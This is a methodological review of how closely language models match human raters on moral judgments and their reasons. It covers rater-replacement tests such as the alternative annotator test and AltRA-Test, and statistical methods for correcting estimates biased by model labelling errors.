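Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked people and models for their reasons as well as their verdicts. They chose 500 items from ETHICS, a public set of moral judgment questions, with 100 from each of its five parts:

- **Commonsense morality:** whether an action is morally wrong.
- **Deontology:** whether an excuse for not doing something is reasonable.
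- **Justice:** whether a person's claim to deserve some treatment is reasonable.
- **Utilitarianism:** which of two outcomes is better.
- **Virtue:** whether a person's behaviour shows a given trait.

Three people from a pool of five labelled each item, and all five had a broadly Central European background. The models included two from the Slovene-centred GaMS family, which is built on Google's Gemma. All the items were in English, so the results don't show how any model handles Slovene. The table gives the share of items on which each model matched the human majority.

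| | All | Commonsense | Deontology | Justice | Utilitarianism | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Gemma (27B) | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GaMS (27B) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
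| GaMS (12B) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Gemma (12B) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Pairs of people agreed with each other on 88.1 percent of the verdicts. The three leading models have similar scores, but theirs measure agreement with the majority, which is easier to match than one person. If all the labels are yes/no choices, 88.1 percent agreement between pairs means that all three people agreed on about 82 percent of the items. Claude's agreement with a single person could then be from 83 to 90 percent, depending on how many of its disagreements with the majority were on items where the people were split. The human figure is within this range, so it is unclear whether Claude agrees with a person as often as another person does.

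The reported kappas also favour the models because they imply a lower level of chance agreement for the models than for the people. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT have kappas of about 0.85 with the majority, and the people have 0.755 with one another. The models' kappas imply chance agreement of about 22 percent, which is too low for yes/no questions with fairly balanced answers. The calculation probably pooled the labels from all five parts, which would treat "option A" as a possible answer to a question about an excuse. With the chance agreement of about 51 percent implied by the human figures, the leading models' kappas would be around 0.76, practically the same as the people's.

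For three of the five parts, raters also chose their reasons from fixed lists. One list had ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises, and raters could choose several. Jaccard overlap measures how much two raters agree on these choices by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one of them chose.

| Agreement on reasons | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
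|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense: principles (Jaccard) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Deontology: principles (Jaccard) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Deontology: why the excuse succeeds or fails | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Justice: reason | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Models agree with people much less on reasons than on verdicts, but people also agree with one another much less on reasons. The gap between the first and last columns is only 3 to 10 points, and the last column includes the weaker open models. Most of the low overlap therefore comes from the difficulty of choosing one reason over another, and a smaller part is specific to models.

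People and models differed most clearly in their reasons for rejecting excuses. In one item, a person is asked about paying cash at a toll booth and says they don't have to because they stole the car. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. The models seem to have judged the theft itself, while the people judged whether it had anything to do with the toll. Across the deontology items, people's most common choice was "irrelevant" (38 percent), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time.

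Machidon and colleagues describe this as moral overreach by the models. The difference could also come from how raters used the list, since stealing a car is both morally wrong and irrelevant to the toll, and the form allowed only one answer. Five people with similar backgrounds may share an understanding of "irrelevant" that the instructions did not state, much as the experts on the German moralization project seemed to share a concept that their guide didn't fully convey. But the models also chose different principles, which suggests a more general difference. For excuses, people cited promise-keeping most often, in 27 percent of their choices. Models cited it far less often, and cited harm, respect and justice more.

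The models wrote these reasons when asked, and the reasons may not be what produced their verdicts. They still matter to researchers who want to use them as data. Those researchers could not infer from 89 percent agreement on verdicts that a model's stated reasons would match people's equally well.

### Matching the spread of verdicts

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can reproduce disagreement, which the comparisons so far do not test. They used everyday conflicts from the forum r/AmITheAsshole, where users describe what they did and others reply with a verdict. The team collected posts from the second half of 2024, had GPT-4o-mini retell them in neutral language, and kept only the 7 percent that GPT-4o-mini never recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma.

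Each of ten models gave as many verdicts per dilemma as there were human ones. Agreement was measured as the gap between the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of the model's verdicts that rated it acceptable. If 60 percent of people accept the behaviour and 95 percent of the model's verdicts rate it acceptable, the gap is 0.35. The best single models, from OpenAI, had an average gap of 0.25, and Claude models had 0.28. Having the model adopt an age and gender that users had disclosed about themselves did not reduce the gap. Mixing answers from different models reduced it to 0.22.

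Some simple strategies help to interpret these numbers. Across the dilemmas, the share of people in the majority was spread almost evenly from 50 to 100 percent, so it averaged about 75 percent. The calculated rows in the table assume this even spread.

| | Average gap | Gap where people split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Another 32 people (calculated) | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Mixed panel of models | 0.22 | about 0.30 |
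| OpenAI models | 0.25 | about 0.34 |
| Always giving the majority's verdict (calculated) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Accepting the behaviour half the time (calculated) | 0.25 | 0 |

An average gap of 0.25 is therefore no better than tossing a coin for every verdict, but a model that always gave the majority's verdict would also get it. The breakdown by consensus separates these cases. The models came close to people where nearly everyone agreed, which coin tosses would not, and did badly where people were divided. On the most divided dilemmas, they often gave the same answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable". The mixed panel's gap on these dilemmas was about three times what a second group of people would show by chance.

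The comparison assumes that repeated answers from one model should vary as much as answers from different people. How much the model's answers vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its output. Russo and colleagues tried temperatures of 0 and 1 and reported the results for 1, which were better. A model might also give the same answer each time even if it could estimate how divided people are. Asking it for the percentage of people who would find the behaviour acceptable would test this directly. The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard, because people choose which posts to reply to and can read earlier comments before giving a verdict.

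The models' explanations were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common made up 82 percent of the models' mentions but 35 percent of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same for both, so the models mostly gave the common human reasons and left out the rarer ones.

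To widen the range, the team sampled sets of values in proportion to how often people cite them on a given topic, and told the model to reason from a different set each time. By their measure, this improved the match with human verdicts by 64 percent. The result is promising, but the method needs a large collection of human explanations for each topic to reproduce their variety.

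## Tests of whether a model can replace a rater

Most comparisons report one score for the model and another for people, and leave readers to decide whether the model is good enough. In a few newer procedures, researchers set the rule for replacing a rater before they see the results. These procedures are meant for annotation in general, and researchers have rarely applied them to moral or value labels.

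### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 texts. Like the leave-one-out scoring of the Reddit coders, it compares the model with one person at a time. For a yes/no label, the test works as follows.

1. Leave out one rater. For each text, count how many of the remaining raters match the model and how many match the person left out. Whichever has more matches is closer on that text, and equal counts are a tie.
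2. Take the share of texts on which the person was closer and subtract the share on which the model was closer. The result is the person's lead.
3. Choose a margin, the largest lead to tolerate given that the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether the lead is reliably below the margin.
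5. Do this for every rater, then correct for running several tests. With three raters, the correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027.
6. Count the raters for whom the model passes. If it wins against at least half of them, it can replace human raters.

Suppose coders A, B and C and a model mark 100 texts for loyalty, with a margin of 0.15. On 10 texts, the coders all agree and the model differs. Only A differs from the other two coders and the model on 12 texts, only B on 8, and only C on 1.

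| Coder left out | Model closer | Coder closer | Tied | Coder's lead | p-value | Model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 78 | −0.02 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 10 | 82 | 0.02 | 0.001 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 10 | 89 | 0.09 | 0.032 | No |

The model beats two of the three coders and passes the test. Without the correction it would also have beaten C, since the p-value of 0.032 is below the usual 0.05 threshold. The margin matters more than the correction. With a margin of 0.1 the model would beat only A and fail the test, and with a margin of zero it would beat none of the coders. Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own data, where four models passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one with a margin below 0.05.

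Rare labels are a more serious problem for moral foundations. Calderon and colleagues note that a model can pass by always giving the most common answer, because most texts then end in ties. Suppose three coders mark sanctity in the same 5 of 100 texts, and a model never marks it. Each coder leads the model by only 0.05, so the model passes against all three, even when the allowed margin is 0.1. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting the texts so that each label counts equally. The five sanctity texts then carry half the weight, each coder's lead rises to 0.5, and the model fails. The weighted version is probably the better choice for testing a single foundation.

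The original study's closest match to moral labels is a set of climate news articles with 22 yes/no questions, three of them about morality (for example, whether a story contains a moral message). Five of six models passed on the whole set, but the study does not score the moral questions separately. The overall result is weak evidence about those three questions, because on another dataset most models passed on two of four questions and failed on the other two.

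### A test on moral judgments

The alternative annotator test needs raters who each label a fair number of the same texts, which many crowdsourced datasets lack. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each of its 300 rounds draws a random sample of texts and three human labels for each text, then computes Krippendorff's alpha before and after replacing one of the three labels with the model's. The model passes if, in at least 95 percent of the rounds, the replacement increases the raters' disagreement (one minus alpha) by no more than 10 percent.

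Scruples, one of their 20 datasets, contains moral judgments of real-life anecdotes, with about 30 human labels per anecdote. The human alpha was 0.38, so the mixed panel has to stay above about 0.32, with some room for sampling error. When the models reasoned before answering, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.45 and GPT-5.6 Terra raised it to 0.39. GPT-5.6 Luna lowered it to 0.35, and the best open-weight model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, lowered it to 0.27.

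Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include Gemini. If Gemini and the people use each label about equally often, an alpha of 0.45 therefore means that Gemini agrees with a person at about 0.49, compared with 0.38 between two people. This is good evidence that Gemini can replace one of the raters on such a panel. As with GPT-4 on Reddit, it is weaker evidence that the model can replace the whole panel, because a rater who always gave the shared reading would agree with a person at about 0.62. Scruples concerns how people judge behaviour, so the result may not carry over to labelling moral foundations.

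The test's tolerance grows as human agreement falls. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once the human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. The Reddit coders' F1-kappa was 0.19 for authority and 0.16 for purity, so those labels would probably not qualify for the test.

A pass also means that the model agrees with the largest group of raters. In simulations with two groups of raters, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the other group was much larger. The coders of the Twitter and Reddit corpora lean liberal, so a model that read texts as conservatives do could fail for that reason alone. Running the test within each group helps if the dataset records which group each rater belongs to. On a set of chatbot safety ratings, four models passed with all raters pooled, but only one passed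 in all 13 demographic groups.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule, which requires a model to be statistically indistinguishable from a human rater. The model it tested passed on film ratings and failed on political fact-checking, but the paper did not test moral labels. A model can also fail this kind of rule by making a panel more consistent. For example, Gemini's gain of 0.07 on Scruples is larger than the tolerance of 0.06, so Gemini would fail the two-sided version of Omar and colleagues' test at the same setting. Failing Gemini for this reason would be right in a study of how much people differ, but strange in a study that needs a single label per text.

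### Whether models and people find the same texts hard

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tests whether a model behaves like one more human coder, but sets no pass mark. It uses one yes/no labelling task from each of 14 political science papers. Three doctoral students (the study's authors) and 13 models labelled the same 100 texts per task, using the same written instructions. Each of 165 crowdworkers also labelled 20 texts from one task.

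| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between two students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and a student (12 models) | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Models' match with one student where the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models' match with one student where the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

The second row leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. Crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the newer models did. One of the 14 tasks, deciding whether a passage of a party manifesto uses moral rhetoric, is close to moral annotation. The students' alpha on it was 0.46, but the main results group the tasks and give no separate model score for this one.

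The students had no training and did not discuss difficult cases, so they were an easier standard for a model to meet than a trained team would be. Rewriting the guide for one task to make it clearer raised the students' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64, and several newer models reached 0.54 or more. Some of a model's apparent weakness may therefore come from a vague guide.

Five subject specialists then each labelled 20 texts from one of two tasks, on climate change as a security issue or on World Bank loan conditions. Half were the texts the models agreed on most, and half were the ones they agreed on least. The specialists agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on the first half and 60 percent on the second, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Each figure is based on only about 40 pairs of labels, and neither task is a moral one. Still, the drop is large and fits the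 pattern among the students. This supports running several models and sending the texts they disagree about to people.

Similar rates of disagreement can hide a bias in one direction, so they don't show that models and people are interchangeable. Suppose coders A and B each mark loyalty in 30 of 100 texts, with 20 texts in common. They agree on 80 texts. A model marks all 40 texts that either coder marked, plus 10 more. It also agrees with each coder on 80 texts, and its alpha with each of them (0.58) is higher than their alpha with each other (0.52). The same texts are hard for the model, which disagrees with A on half of the texts that divide the coders and on an eighth of the rest. But it marks loyalty in 50 percent of the texts, while each coder marks it in 30 percent.

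Comparing models with one another may not reveal such a bias either, because a text that every model misreads in the same way will look easy to label. These tests also cannot detect an error that the models share with the human raters, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge.

### How label errors change a study's conclusions

As the invented sanctity counts showed, a model can score well and still greatly overstate how common a label is. If a foundation is present in 5 percent of texts, and a model finds 80 percent of those texts but wrongly marks 12 percent of the others, the share of texts it marks is

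0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.12 = 0.04 + 0.114 = 0.154

The foundation appears to be in 15.4 percent of the texts, three times the true share.

The model's errors also distort comparisons between groups. If a second group of texts has the foundation twice as often, at 10 percent, the model marks 18.8 percent of them, so a doubling looks like an increase of about a fifth. The model can also show a difference that doesn't exist. If both groups have the foundation in 5 percent of texts but the model's false-alarm rate is 12 percent in one and 6 percent in the other, it marks 15.4 percent of the first and 9.7 percent of the second. This could happen if one group uses more religious words in passing and the model treats them as signs of sanctity.

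*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) found that ChatGPT's errors in coding text from refugees and others varied with whether a person was a refugee and with the gender of their eldest child. In many cases, regression coefficients based on ChatGPT's labels were very different from those based on experts' labels. The codes did not come from a moral or value scheme, and ChatGPT has changed a great deal since, but errors that vary with people's characteristics can bias regressions that use any kind of label.

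Errors also matter when a researcher uses the label to explain something else. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) studies this case with simulations. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many more shares a post gets when it expresses the foundation. Of the posts marked by the model above, 26 percent really express it, compared with 1.2 percent of the unmarked posts. Comparing the two groups therefore recovers only about a quarter of the true difference, even if the errors have nothing to do with sharing, so a real effect could easily go unnoticed.

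### Correcting estimates with a human-labelled sample

A researcher can correct these estimates without knowing in advance what kind of errors the model makes. The simplest correction is to replace the model's labels with human labels where they are available, but this changes the estimate very little. If coders label 500 of 10,000 texts, the estimate falls only from 15.4 to 14.9 percent, because the model's errors remain in the other 9,500.

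Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, use the sample to measure the errors instead. Their method, design-based supervised learning, requires the researcher to choose the texts for human labelling at random, with a known probability above zero for every text. In the example it works like this:

1. Coders label a random 500 texts and find the foundation in 25. The model marked 20 of those 25, and 57 of the other 475.
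2. The researcher uses the sample to turn the model's labels into predictions of the human ones. A marked text has a predicted value of 20/77, or 0.26, and an unmarked text 5/423, or 0.012. The full method can also use other information about each text.
3. Each text outside the sample keeps its predicted value. Each text in the sample gets its predicted value plus (human label − predicted value) / 0.05, where 0.05 is the probability of being sampled.
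4. The researcher averages these values or uses them in a regression.

The values average 5 percent here, although those for single texts look odd (a text that both the model and the coders marked gets about 15). *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) notes that the inference stays valid however biased the model's predictions are.

An estimate that combines human and model labels can be valid but only slightly more precise than one from the human labels alone. In the example, the 500 human labels alone would also give 5 percent, with a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point. Adding the model's labels for all 10,000 texts reduces the standard error to 0.9, about what 600 human labels would achieve, so this model saves the researcher about 100 human labels. A model with fewer false alarms would save more.

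Very small samples are risky for rare labels. If a moral foundation is present in 5 percent of texts, a random sample of 25 will contain no examples of it more than a quarter of the time. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) report in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* that with 25 human labels, the method's confidence intervals contained the right answer more than 86 percent of the time on each of 17 tasks, but these were general social science tasks, not labeling of moral foundations or Schwartz values.

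The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct, so it moves the estimate towards whatever the coders' rule produces. For sanctity in the Twitter corpus, the any-rater rule gives more than twice the share that the majority rule does. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses human labels that contain errors. *Observational Equivalence* suggests reporting a range when some texts have no single right answer. If 4 percent of texts clearly express a foundation and another 6 percent could be read either way, the study would report a range of 4 to 10 percent.
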